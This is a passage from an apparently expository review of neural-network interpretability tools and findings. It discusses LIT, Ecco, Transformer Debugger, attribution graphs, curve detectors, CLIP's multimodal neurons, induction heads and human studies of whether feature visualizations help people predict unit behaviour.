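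The steering result supports the botanical half of that conclusion, but the test was fairly easy, because almost any push towards the topic of a garden would produce plants. A prompt about a factory would have been harder. Steering with an unrelated feature at the same strength would also show how much the text changes anyway. And steering shows what a direction does when someone adds it, possibly at strengths the model never reaches by itself.

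In another example, a user interested in superheroes found feature 6610 and selected names such as "Superman" and "Batman" in a test sentence. The map then highlighted three other features that fired on the same names. The top examples for one of them, 12945, had nothing in common. Another, 9638, lay close to 6610 and fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the monkey king of Chinese legend. The user decided that 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises and 6610 represents heroes in general. The evidence for 9638 is decent. If 6610 represents heroes in general, it should fire on Hercules, but the tests that Li and colleagues describe for it use superheroes.

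### What a case study and twelve users can establish

Papers on such systems usually support them with examples like these and a small user study. Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students who had taken part in language-model research, three of whom had experience with explainability. After 20 minutes of training, each student spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. Average ratings on a questionnaire afterward ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again.

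The study is good evidence that people who already know about sparse autoencoders can learn to use ConceptViz quickly and enjoy it. It also produced useful complaints, including one student's comment that steering sometimes took several attempts before it revealed anything.

The study is much weaker evidence that ConceptViz helps people understand features. Li and colleagues don't report whether the students agreed on a feature for "negative emotions", or how well their choices held up. No comparison group used ordinary Neuronpedia dashboards. The ratings are probably generous, because the people who built the system had just trained the participants and paid them $20 each. Many students said they had discovered unexpected behaviour in features, but they could have been mistaken without knowing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the participants weren't novices and that guided tasks may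 not represent real research.

Case studies show that a system can lead to an interesting finding, but researchers tend to publish the sessions that worked, so readers can't tell how many went nowhere or ended in a wrong conclusion. A better study would give participants a model with a behaviour the researchers already know about, perhaps because they built it in, and count how many participants find it with each tool. This would take more resources, but it would measure how well each tool helps people reach correct conclusions.

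### LIT: editing the sentence

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) is for people who want to know where their text model fails. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser page connected to a Python server that holds the model. The page has tables, projection plots, attention patterns and salience maps, which colour the words that seem to matter most to a prediction. Because the page stays connected to the model, users can edit a sentence and see the new prediction straight away.

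In their first example, Tenney and colleagues asked how well a version of BERT that classifies film reviews handles negation. They searched the dataset for "not" and found 56 sentences, and the linked table of scores showed that BERT had classified all of them correctly. But if most of the 56 were negative, a model that simply treated "not" as a sign of a negative review would do nearly as well.

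They then opened one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." In the salience map, "not" and "ultimate" appeared to matter most, so they tested this with two edits. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. The second result is more informative because a model that simply counted bad words would have scored "not the worst" as very negative. BERT therefore seems to combine the two words in roughly the right way. This is only one sentence, but LIT can also generate edits automatically, for example by swapping words, so a user could run the same test on many sentences.

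Another example depended more on the linked views. Tenney and colleagues loaded a model that decides whom a pronoun refers to, along with a set of sentences that each mention an occupation and another person. In a sentence like "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair", "she" refers to the technician. They selected occupations in which fewer than 25 percent of workers are women, and the table of scores split the selection by pronoun and by correct answer. When the correct answer was the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83 percent of the time and female pronouns 37.5 percent of the time, a gap that the overall accuracy would not have shown.

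The final example was a summary containing the garbled phrase "replaces as captain by former captain". Tenney and colleagues used LIT to retrieve the 25 training examples closest to the model's internal state at that point. These contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times, which they took as a sign that the training data had pushed the model towards the phrase. They may be right, but stories similar to one about a cricket captain would contain "captain" anyway. A proper test would retrain the model without those examples, which no interface can do instantly.

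LIT is designed to work with any model that Python can call, so methods that use a particular model's internals require extra code. In 2020, it could handle about 10,000 examples at a time.

### Ecco: following a prediction through the layers

Ecco (Alammar, 2021) is a notebook library for transformers. Its most distinctive displays show how a prediction develops from layer to layer. Alammar gave DistilGPT-2, a small six-layer model, the text "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the continuations "is" and "are". The correct answer is "are" because the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

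Normally only the last layer's vector goes through the output matrix, which turns it into a score for every token. Ecco applies the same matrix to the vector after each layer, which gives a provisional ranking of tokens at each layer. In DistilGPT-2, "is" ranked above "are" after each of the first five layers, and the final layer reversed the order.

The display can't distinguish between two explanations. The more obvious one is that the model wrongly favors "cabinet" until its last layer corrects the mistake. The other is that the information about "keys" was there all along, but in a form that the output matrix doesn't read properly until the final layer has transformed it. Alammar asks why five layers fail, but describes no intervention to answer the question.

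One experiment is to replace "keys" with "key" and see which layers' output vectors change. If the last token's vectors after layer 3 hardly differ between the two sentences, information about whether the noun is singular or plural hasn't reached that token yet.

### Transformer Debugger: switching off a component

OpenAI released Transformer Debugger in March 2024 so that users could run that kind of test without writing code. It is for questions such as why a small language model outputs one token instead of another, or why a head attends to a particular token (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, *Transformer Debugger*, 2024). It identifies the neurons, heads and autoencoder features that contribute to the behaviour, shows an automatically written explanation of each, and traces the connections between them. The user can then change the computation and see how the behaviour responds. OpenAI's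 Jan Leike called it a quick way "to discover circuits manually" (InfoQ, *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool*, 2024).

OpenAI's demonstration videos use a task that researchers had already studied in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The user of the debugger tries to find out why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Part of the known answer is a group of name mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. The user can check a candidate head by ablating it and seeing whether the preference for "Mary" shrinks.

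Ablation is more direct than reading an attention pattern, but it can also mislead. Earlier research on this task found backup heads, which start copying the name when the usual heads are missing. Suppose the score for "Mary" is 4 points above the score for "John", and one head supplies 3 of the 4. Ablating that head should reduce the lead to 1. If backup heads then add 2 points, the lead falls only to 3, and the user would conclude that the head contributes only 1 point.

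*The Hydra Effect* reports that this kind of self-repair makes two natural measures of a component's importance agree much less than expected. The direct effect is what the component contributes to the output while everything else runs normally, which is 3 points in this example. The total effect is how much the output changes when the component is removed, which is 1 point. Both are accurate, so a debugger that displays either number has to label it.

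The debugger's written explanations need more caution. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Only a little over 1,000, or about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered an explanation to cover most of a neuron's strongest responses. Most of these high-scoring neurons weren't very interesting. An explanation is therefore best treated as a guess to check against the evidence from ablation.

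Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to the tool's code in June 2024, less than three months after its release.

### Attribution graphs: from input to output

With Transformer Debugger, the user assembles a circuit one component at a time, while an attribution graph shows a candidate for the whole circuit at once. On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that computes these graphs for open models, along with an interface on Neuronpedia for exploring them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

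Computing a graph starts with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing a layer's activations, it learns to imitate an MLP layer, predicting the layer's output from its input through a dictionary of features. The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt, so that the final output stays the same.
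3. Keep the attention weights fixed at the values they had in the original run.
4. Calculate how much each part contributes directly to each later part.

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the transcoders' errors and the candidate output tokens. An arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the virtual weight, is how much the target's input rises for each unit of $a_s$. The table gives made-up arrows into the output "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

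| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Strength of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural noun" feature on "keys" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Singular noun" feature on "cabinet" | 3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Transcoder error in layer 3 | – | – | 0.6 |
| 40 weak features | 0.4 each | 0.1 each | 0.04 each, 1.6 in total |

A full graph has far too many nodes to read, so the software prunes the weak ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops every arrow below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the 40 weak features would disappear, and the remaining arrows would add up to 1.7, about half of the real total of 3.3. The reader would see "keys" competing with "cabinet" and no sign that many small contributions together mattered almost as much.

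*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a better rule, which circuit-tracer supports. It ranks nodes and arrows by their total influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes. The word "keys" may have no direct arrow to "are", but it stays in the graph because it feeds the plural feature. Before this step, the method limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features to limit memory use. Any pruned graph looks simpler than the computation, so a graph with five nodes may mean that the model did something simple or that the threshold was high. Loosening the pruning will show which explanation is correct.

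An error node stands for the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has arrows going out but none coming in, so a reader tracing the graph backwards can't go past it, and loosening the pruning doesn't help. In the example, the absolute values of the arrows add up to 5.1 points, and the error supplies 0.6 of them, or 12 percent. But errors in earlier layers can also feed the features. If half of the plural feature's activation came from such errors, another 1.0 of the 5.1 would be unexplained, and the share would rise to 31 percent. The most useful number to check before believing a graph is therefore the share of the output's total influence that traces back to error nodes.

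Another limitation is that the attention weights are fixed, so the graph can show that information moved from "keys" to the end of the sentence, but not why a head attended to "keys". Kamath and colleagues' method, which HeadVis uses, is an attempt to explain this by splitting an attention score into pairs of features.

People also shape the final diagram. Even a pruned graph can contain dozens of features with similar meanings, which researchers usually merge by hand into supernodes, such as one box for all the features related to plural nouns. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate much of the grouping, and Neuronpedia can display the results. With either method, the label on a box is an interpretation of the features inside it.

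Users can also check a graph's predictions, because circuit-tracer lets them change a feature's value and run the model again. Turning off the plural feature should lower the score of "are" by 2.0. If the score falls by only 0.5, other components may have compensated, as the backup heads do for "Mary", or the attention weights may have shifted once the software stopped holding them fixed.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* summarizes work by Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who applied this kind of check to whether language models plan rhymes in advance. They required a feature to predict the rhyming word before the model writes it and to have a causal effect on that word. A graph can suggest that a feature meets both conditions, but testing the causal one requires intervening on the model itself.

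## Which findings began with someone looking at a picture?

Researchers use an attribution graph to suggest a mechanism, then test it by intervening on the model. Several of the best-known findings about neural networks came about similarly, when a researcher noticed something odd or regular in a display, guessed what it meant, and then designed tests. The tests supported most of the guesses below, but researchers rarely publish guesses that fail, so these cases can't show how often a first impression is right.

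### Curve detectors

In mid-2018, Chris Olah noticed that InceptionV1's curve detectors form a family. Layer 3b has ten of them, and their feature visualizations each show an arc at a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) say in *Curve Detectors* that they understood the basics at first glance and expected the rest to take a week, but it took months.

Checking what these neurons detect took time because the pictures fit other explanations too. Many of the photographs that most activate one of them, 3b:379, show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Cammarata sorted over 800 images from across the neuron's range of activations into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. But the neuron fires on only 11 percent of inputs, usually weakly,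 and most of the images he labelled as curves would fall in the range where it fires weakly or not at all.

Counting images may be the wrong way to judge a curve detector, since a weak activation has little effect on later layers. Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each activation $a$ by its size, so that its share of the neuron's output is proportional to $a \cdot p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is how often it occurs. If a neuron outputs 1 on 90 images and 20 on another 10, the strong cases are 10 percent of the images but 200/290, or 69 percent, of the output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of 3b:379's output.

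Cammarata and colleagues put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images, and they have some evidence for this. Attribution images, which show what in a photograph excited the neuron, revealed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as something else. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Still, 55 percent is lower than one would expect from the pictures.

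Computer-drawn curves avoid the labelling problem, because the researcher knows the radius and orientation of each one. The best of them activated curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Researchers also drew angles to test whether the neurons would respond to any shape with the right orientation. The neurons responded to angles, but more strongly as the corner became rounder. The same experiments showed that barely perceptible changes in a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness the feature visualizations hadn't suggested.

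*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence, a version of the curve neurons with hand-set weights. It responded to drawn curves much as the real neurons did across a range of radii and orientations, and this evidence doesn't depend on choosing the right images.

Cammarata and colleagues plotted the responses of the ten curve-detecting neurons in 3b around a circle and found two large gaps between orientations, which they partly explained by other neurons that detect curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later reported curve detectors in addition to these ten, which show up only in the features of a sparse autoencoder and not in any single neuron.

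### The neuron for cats and cars

Unit 4e:55 fires on cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Its top photographs could mean that it detects something cats and cars share, since a cat's eyes look a bit like headlights. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) used optimized images to test this. One showed a whole cat's head, including the whiskers, and another showed the chrome and corners of a car. Whiskers would not help a neuron detect round shiny things, so Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron detects cats or cars.

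This finding was checked by comparing one kind of picture with another, without intervening on the network. The evidence for polysemantic units in general is stronger because it also includes the network's weights. Olah and colleagues followed a car detector in layer 4c into the next layer, where the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network already had a clean car detector, so these mixed neurons can't be the result of it confusing cars with dogs.

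Other researchers had seen such neurons before. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists reports from 2016 onwards, including one in which neurons of a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. It also cites a finding that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Goh and colleagues found single neurons easier to interpret in CLIP, but they describe this as a qualitative impression.

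### Weight banding

Ludwig Schubert discovered weight banding by accident and took it for a bug. He was looking at a display of weights rather than activations. For each neuron, the display uses non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the weights from the previous layer's hundreds of channels to three, which it draws as red, green and blue. These small pictures vary a lot in most layers, but in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, nearly all of them had the same horizontal stripes.

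In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) suspected that global average pooling causes the horizontal stripes in neurons' weights. Pooling takes the 7 by 7 grid of activations in each channel of the last convolutional layer and averages it into one number, so later layers can't distinguish the top of the image from the bottom. A neuron with striped weights treats each row of its input differently but ignores horizontal position, so it can respond to sky above grass but not to grass above sky. This preserves some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard.

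They tested this by training networks in different ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate the training images by 90 degrees | Stripes become vertical |
| Remove the pooling step | Stripes disappear |
| Pool along rows only | Stripes disappear from the last layer but appear in the one before |

The rotation test rules out a bug in the drawing code, which would have kept the stripes horizontal. Removing the pooling tests the hypothesis directly, though it also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights and made the network overfit. When the researchers retrained three standard networks with each of the first two changes, InceptionV1 and ResNet50 behaved as predicted, but they were surprised that VGG19 kept its stripes without the pooling. Pooling is therefore a cause of the stripes in some networks, but probably not the only one.

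Petrov and colleagues didn't know whether the stripes are good or bad for a network and had no advice for designers. But the finding is unusually well supported because they changed the suspected cause and retrained, whereas most interpretability work only examines trained networks.

### Neurons that respond to written words

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found CLIP's Spider-Man neuron in a display of top-activating examples. Goh and colleagues then examined a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer, which represents the layer better than a few striking neurons do. They judged 76 percent interpretable, 18 percent polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6 percent not yet interpretable. With only 50 neurons sampled, the interpretable share of the layer could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent.

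"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also checks a few neurons against many images. For one that responds to Donald Trump, the team labelled about 650 images by hand, and over 90 percent of those with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to him. While labelling, they noticed that images about black and gay rights had strongly negative activations, but there were only four of them. So they searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each before measuring any activations. The new images reliably gave activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Patterns noticed while browsing ought to be tested this way, and here the test took only twenty images.

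Another neuron responded to both "terrorism" and "Islam". To see whether this association was limited to one neuron, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compared the whole layer's activations for images of different words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror".

The misclassification experiments followed from Alec Radford's observation that CLIP was learning to read. If a neuron responds the same way to a word and an object, writing the word on a photograph might change how CLIP classifies it. Chelsea Voss ran the tests. In one, a word was printed eight times in fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. An attack succeeded if the target class became CLIP's top answer. The researchers found some of the words by looking for neurons that respond to text, and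 others by having a program try short class names.

| Word on the photograph | Target class | How they found it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | looking at neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | program | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | looking at neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | looking at neurons | 36.4% |

The words covered only 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. Hiding part of a dog might lower CLIP's confidence that the image shows a dog, but it wouldn't make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank, so the words themselves must be responsible. Looking at neurons produced both the best and the worst attack in the table. It was useful mainly because it suggested trying written words at all. After that, a program could find effective words without any pictures.

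A classifier that must give one label to a photograph of a dog with "pizza" written all over it may choose "pizza" while its activations still contain information about the dog. The result therefore doesn't show that CLIP can't tell a dog from a pizza, though the label is still wrong for anyone relying on it.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* measured what each neuron contributes to the output through later attention heads, instead of looking at the images that activate it. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images and often corresponded to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. This makes CLIP's neurons seem less tidy than they did in the earlier study, although the two studies measured different things. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in a language model that respond to image content,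 and reports that changing them can remove a concept from the model's caption.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads while studying small transformers with no MLP layers. Given the sequence A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability the model assigns to B coming next.

This takes two heads in different layers. The first attends from each token to the one before it and stores information about that earlier token. In the text "7 Q 4 7", for example, the model has to predict what follows the second 7.

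| Token | What the first head writes there | Match with the query of the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | nothing | none |
| Q | "comes after 7" | strong |
| 4 | "comes after Q" | none |
| 7 | "comes after 4" | none |

The second head, the induction head, forms a query at the last 7 that matches the keys of tokens that follow a 7. Only Q's key matches, so the head attends to Q, its OV circuit copies Q to the output, and the model predicts Q. A single layer can't do this because Q's key would contain information only about Q, not about the 7 before it.

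An attention pattern on ordinary text can't show whether a head is following this rule or using knowledge of common phrases. But the heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no such phrases. Elhage and colleagues also identified both halves of the mechanism in the weights. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that what the heads do looks a little like "implementing an algorithm".

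The group's second paper on the subject, in 2022, examined whether these heads matter in larger models. It measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts text after seeing more of it, as the average loss (prediction error) on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th. For example, a loss of 2.0 on the 500th token and 2.3 on the 50th gives a score of −0.3. A more negative score means more in-context learning. In models with at least two layers, the score improved abruptly early in training, during the same short period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such abrupt improvement.

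Other things could have formed at the same time as the induction heads, so the researchers also intervened. They altered the architecture so that a token's key could include information about the previous token, which makes induction possible in one layer. The jump then came earlier in two-layer models and also appeared in one-layer models. Ablating the induction heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. The evidence for the largest models was correlational, and Quanta suitably hedged its report, writing that the heads "appear to strongly contribute" to those models' abilities.

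### Bright patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Researchers often map how strongly the model's summary token attends to each patch. In DINO, a vision model from Meta, these maps tend to outline the main object. The maps from its successor, DINOv2, had scattered bright spots, often on plain background.

Darcet and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), traced the spots to about 2 percent of patches whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors of single patches were worse at predicting a patch's position from these long vectors than from ordinary ones, but better at predicting what the whole image showed. This suggested that the model was reusing patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image.

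If that is right, giving the model somewhere else to store the information should remove the spots. Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and retrained the models. The long vectors disappeared from the patches and the maps became smooth. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining by moving the activity of a small set of neurons onto one extra token.

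### A curve that counts characters

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines at a fixed width, which requires it to track how many characters it has written on the current line. When they averaged the model's activations for each character count and projected the averages, the points formed a curve that bends through several dimensions.

A curve is useful here because attention heads compare vectors with dot products. If the model stored the count as a single growing number, its dot product with any line width would keep rising with the count and never peak near the end of the line. Now place count $c$ on a circle at an angle of $2c$ degrees, and suppose the line width is 80, which sits at 160 degrees. A head that rotates all the counts by 10 degrees moves 75 to 160 degrees. The dot product is

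$$\cos\big((2c + 10) - 160\big),$$

with the angle in degrees, which is 1 at 75 characters, 0.94 at 65 and 0 at 30. The head responds most when five characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that twist the curve for the character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width. The model then compares the space remaining with the length of the next word. Projections can distort distances, so a tidy curve in a projection doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, they changed the activations along the curve and found that the model's decisions about line breaks changed too. They also used their explanation to construct character sequences that disrupt the counting, and an explanation is unlikely to predict new mistakes by luck. HeadVis later showed that one of the heads that measure line width also does other things, but this doesn't contradict their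 explanation of the counting.

### Did the displays choose the findings?

A neuron page shows a single neuron, and an attention grid can show a sharp diagonal stripe. For some years, researchers using these tools mostly found neurons with clear meanings and attention heads with clean patterns, as one would expect.

The papers give some evidence that what researchers found depended on what was easy to visualize. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve neurons partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and the neurons sit only a few layers from the input. Goh and colleagues studied a mid-sized CLIP model and mention that feature visualization was hard to get working on the largest ones, for reasons they didn't know. Luger and colleagues picked the line-width head as their first example of a polysemantic head because its behaviours separated cleanly, and say that patterns in the middle layers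 are usually harder to read. Their induction score finds heads that copy literally but misses the ones that match rhymes or translations. When OpenAI failed to find a San Francisco neuron in CLIP, the researchers knew that something was missing. The gaps that the extra curve detectors filled were visible in a plot, but nobody could see those detectors until the tool changed.

Olah and colleagues defend open-ended looking by pointing to the history of the microscope. By their account, scientists hardly used microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The drawings were a qualitative result with no hypothesis behind them, and a new science grew from them. Olah and colleagues think interpretability is at a similar stage, without agreed objects of study or standards of evidence. They accept that early observers can be wrong.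 They modelled their three claims about neural networks on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

Both findings began with someone looking at a picture. Nobody would have trained a network on sideways photographs to test for stripes in the last layer before someone had seen the stripes. The same goes for the bright patches, which appeared in a display that people were using to look for objects. Each display showed a whole layer or a whole image at once, so people could see the anomaly without looking for it. It probably wouldn't have been visible on a page for a single neuron.

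But these successes don't resolve the concern about selection, which is whether the neurons people found are typical. A curve detector is real however someone found it, but showing that most neurons are like it requires a sample selected independently of the display, such as Goh and colleagues' 50 neurons. That sample covers only one layer and is limited to what people could recognize from a few kinds of picture.

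New tools still bias what people find, but in a different way. Luger and colleagues point out that the field has little experience with objects that need many dimensions to describe, because a neuron or an autoencoder feature always has a single direction. A sparse autoencoder represents the counting curve, for example, as a family of features, each active over its own range of counts. Someone browsing a catalogue of these features would find a page for lines of around 40 characters and another for around 60, but no page for the curve.

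## Do feature visualizations help people predict what a unit does?

Someone who understands what a unit detects should be able to predict how strongly it will respond to a new image. The researchers in the previous section had often spent months on one network, so their successes don't show how much an ordinary viewer learns from a typical feature visualization. Since 2020, several groups have measured this by showing people visualizations of a unit and counting how often they correctly predict its behaviour.

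### Which of two photographs activates the unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested channels of InceptionV1. They made the feature visualizations with Lucid and its published settings. Other researchers had tuned those settings on InceptionV1, which gave the method an advantage.

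In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. Two new photographs from ImageNet appeared between the two sets, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and the participant had to pick the one with the high activation. The reference images were synthetic images optimized with Lucid in some blocks and photographs, used as a simple baseline, in others.

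Photographs, the baseline, helped participants more than synthetic images did. Ten participants, all familiar with neural networks, chose correctly in 92 ± 2 percent of trials with photographs and 82 ± 4 percent with synthetic images (margins are two standard errors). Without any reference images, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and more often said they were very confident.

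Guessing makes the two scores look closer than they are. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad k = 2a - 1.$$

On this simple model, scoring 82 percent with synthetic images means knowing the answer 64 percent of the time, and scoring 92 percent with photographs means knowing it 84 percent of the time. A second experiment, with 23 people and more channels, gave 72 ± 4 percent for synthetic images and 91 ± 3 percent for photographs, or 44 and 82 percent after the same correction. The score for synthetic images fell by ten points while the score for photographs hardly changed, so the usefulness of synthetic images may depend more than that of photographs on which channels and people are in the sample.

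The second experiment also varied the number of reference images and left out the weakly activating ones in some trials. Accuracy was still higher with photographs than with synthetic images in all four arrangements. With a single strongly activating image, which is how many articles present a unit, accuracy was 73 percent for a photograph and about 65 percent for a synthetic image.

The 10 participants with experience of neural networks did no better than the 13 without it, which is some evidence against the idea that feature visualizations take practice to read, though groups this small could easily hide a moderate difference. The first experiment also included nine channels that looked especially easy to interpret, most of them from a selection in *Feature Visualization*. Accuracy on these was slightly but not significantly higher, and it was still higher with photographs than with feature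 visualizations. So even if articles print only the clearest pictures, they don't seem to exaggerate the method's usefulness much, at least on this task.

Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as explanations of the photographs. The ratings averaged near neutral and varied greatly between participants. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting, and the researchers said they were often surprised when someone got a trial right.

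### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Proponents of synthetic images usually argue that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with its activation. A photograph of a dog's eye nearly always contains the rest of the dog's face, so such photographs can't show whether the unit responds to the eye or to the rest of the face. An optimized image should contain only what raised the activation.

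This claim has a testable consequence. If the eye is the cause, covering the eye will lower the activation a lot and covering the ear will lower it only a little. A person who has learned the cause from a picture should be able to predict this, and a person who has learned only what tends to appear alongside it should do worse. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, built an experiment around this idea:

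1. Take a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1.
2. Slide a square patch over it and find the position that leaves the activation highest and the position that leaves it lowest.
3. Show the participant both versions, along with nine reference images for the unit.
4. Ask which version activates the unit more.

The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers, excluded those who failed attention checks, and analysed data from 50 for each kind of reference image. The two lead researchers, experts who certainly understood the task, also did every trial.

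| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Reference images of any kind helped crowdworkers a little, and no kind helped significantly more than another. People scored above chance even without references because they could guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Simple rules that ignore the unit did at least as well as people without references. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible scored 63 percent, and so did always choosing the version whose patch covers the plainer area. People who saw the most helpful kind of reference image scored only about four points higher than these rules.

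This is good evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but the task may not be sensitive enough to detect a small one. The blurred photographs directly show which region matters most, and they didn't help either, so much of the difficulty probably comes from the trials rather than the reference images. A square patch of fixed size often can't cover the relevant detail precisely, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two versions differed more in activation.

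Pairs of participants who had seen photographs agreed with each other more than pairs who had seen synthetic images. Their agreement scores were 0.33 and 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a synthetic image showed precisely what activates a unit, one would expect viewers to interpret it the same way.

One objection to the earlier experiment is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. A participant might match colours, backgrounds or general style without learning anything about the unit. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how units behave on real photographs, which is fair but doesn't rule out this kind of matching. In the occlusion experiment, both options show the same photograph, so a general resemblance to the reference images can't identify the right answer. Photographs lost their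 lead among crowdworkers in that task, and their lead among experts shrank to four points. Some of the original lead therefore probably came from resemblance, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

The other objection is that experts look at synthetic images and photographs together. In the mixed condition, which combined them, accuracy was 67 percent, no better than with either kind alone. But that condition kept the total at nine images by replacing some photographs with synthetic ones, so it didn't test whether adding synthetic images to a full set of photographs helps. It also covered only the occlusion task. A trial lasting several seconds also can't reproduce the months of testing that Cammarata and colleagues put into curve detectors.

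### Larger models and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used a network from 2014. Newer networks might have clearer units, since a larger network has more units and so less need to pack several features into each one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine classifiers on the two-photograph task. The classifiers ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled images and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

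Units were no easier to interpret in models with more weights or more training images. Accuracy with photographs was around 80 percent for every model, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Accuracy was higher with photographs than with synthetic images for all nine models. Synthetic images worked better for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but still much worse than photographs. This improvement would be expected if sensitivity to noise-like patterns partly explains why synthetic images are less helpful.

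The synthetic images for some models may have been poor, because researchers had tuned the recipe mostly on GoogLeNet and there was no accepted recipe for vision transformers. The team set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each model so that the images would activate their units to a comparable degree. That is a reasonable compromise, but comparisons across models are more trustworthy for photographs than for synthetic images.

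The same study tested the objection that earlier trials used only extreme photographs. Borowski and colleagues had chosen such photographs to give people the best chance of success, and had warned that the results might not carry over to milder ones. For ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, the 2023 study replaced the most activating photograph with one at the 99th percentile, and the least activating one with a correspondingly milder one. A photograph at the 99th percentile is still far from typical, since only about 500 in a set of 50,000 would activate the unit more.

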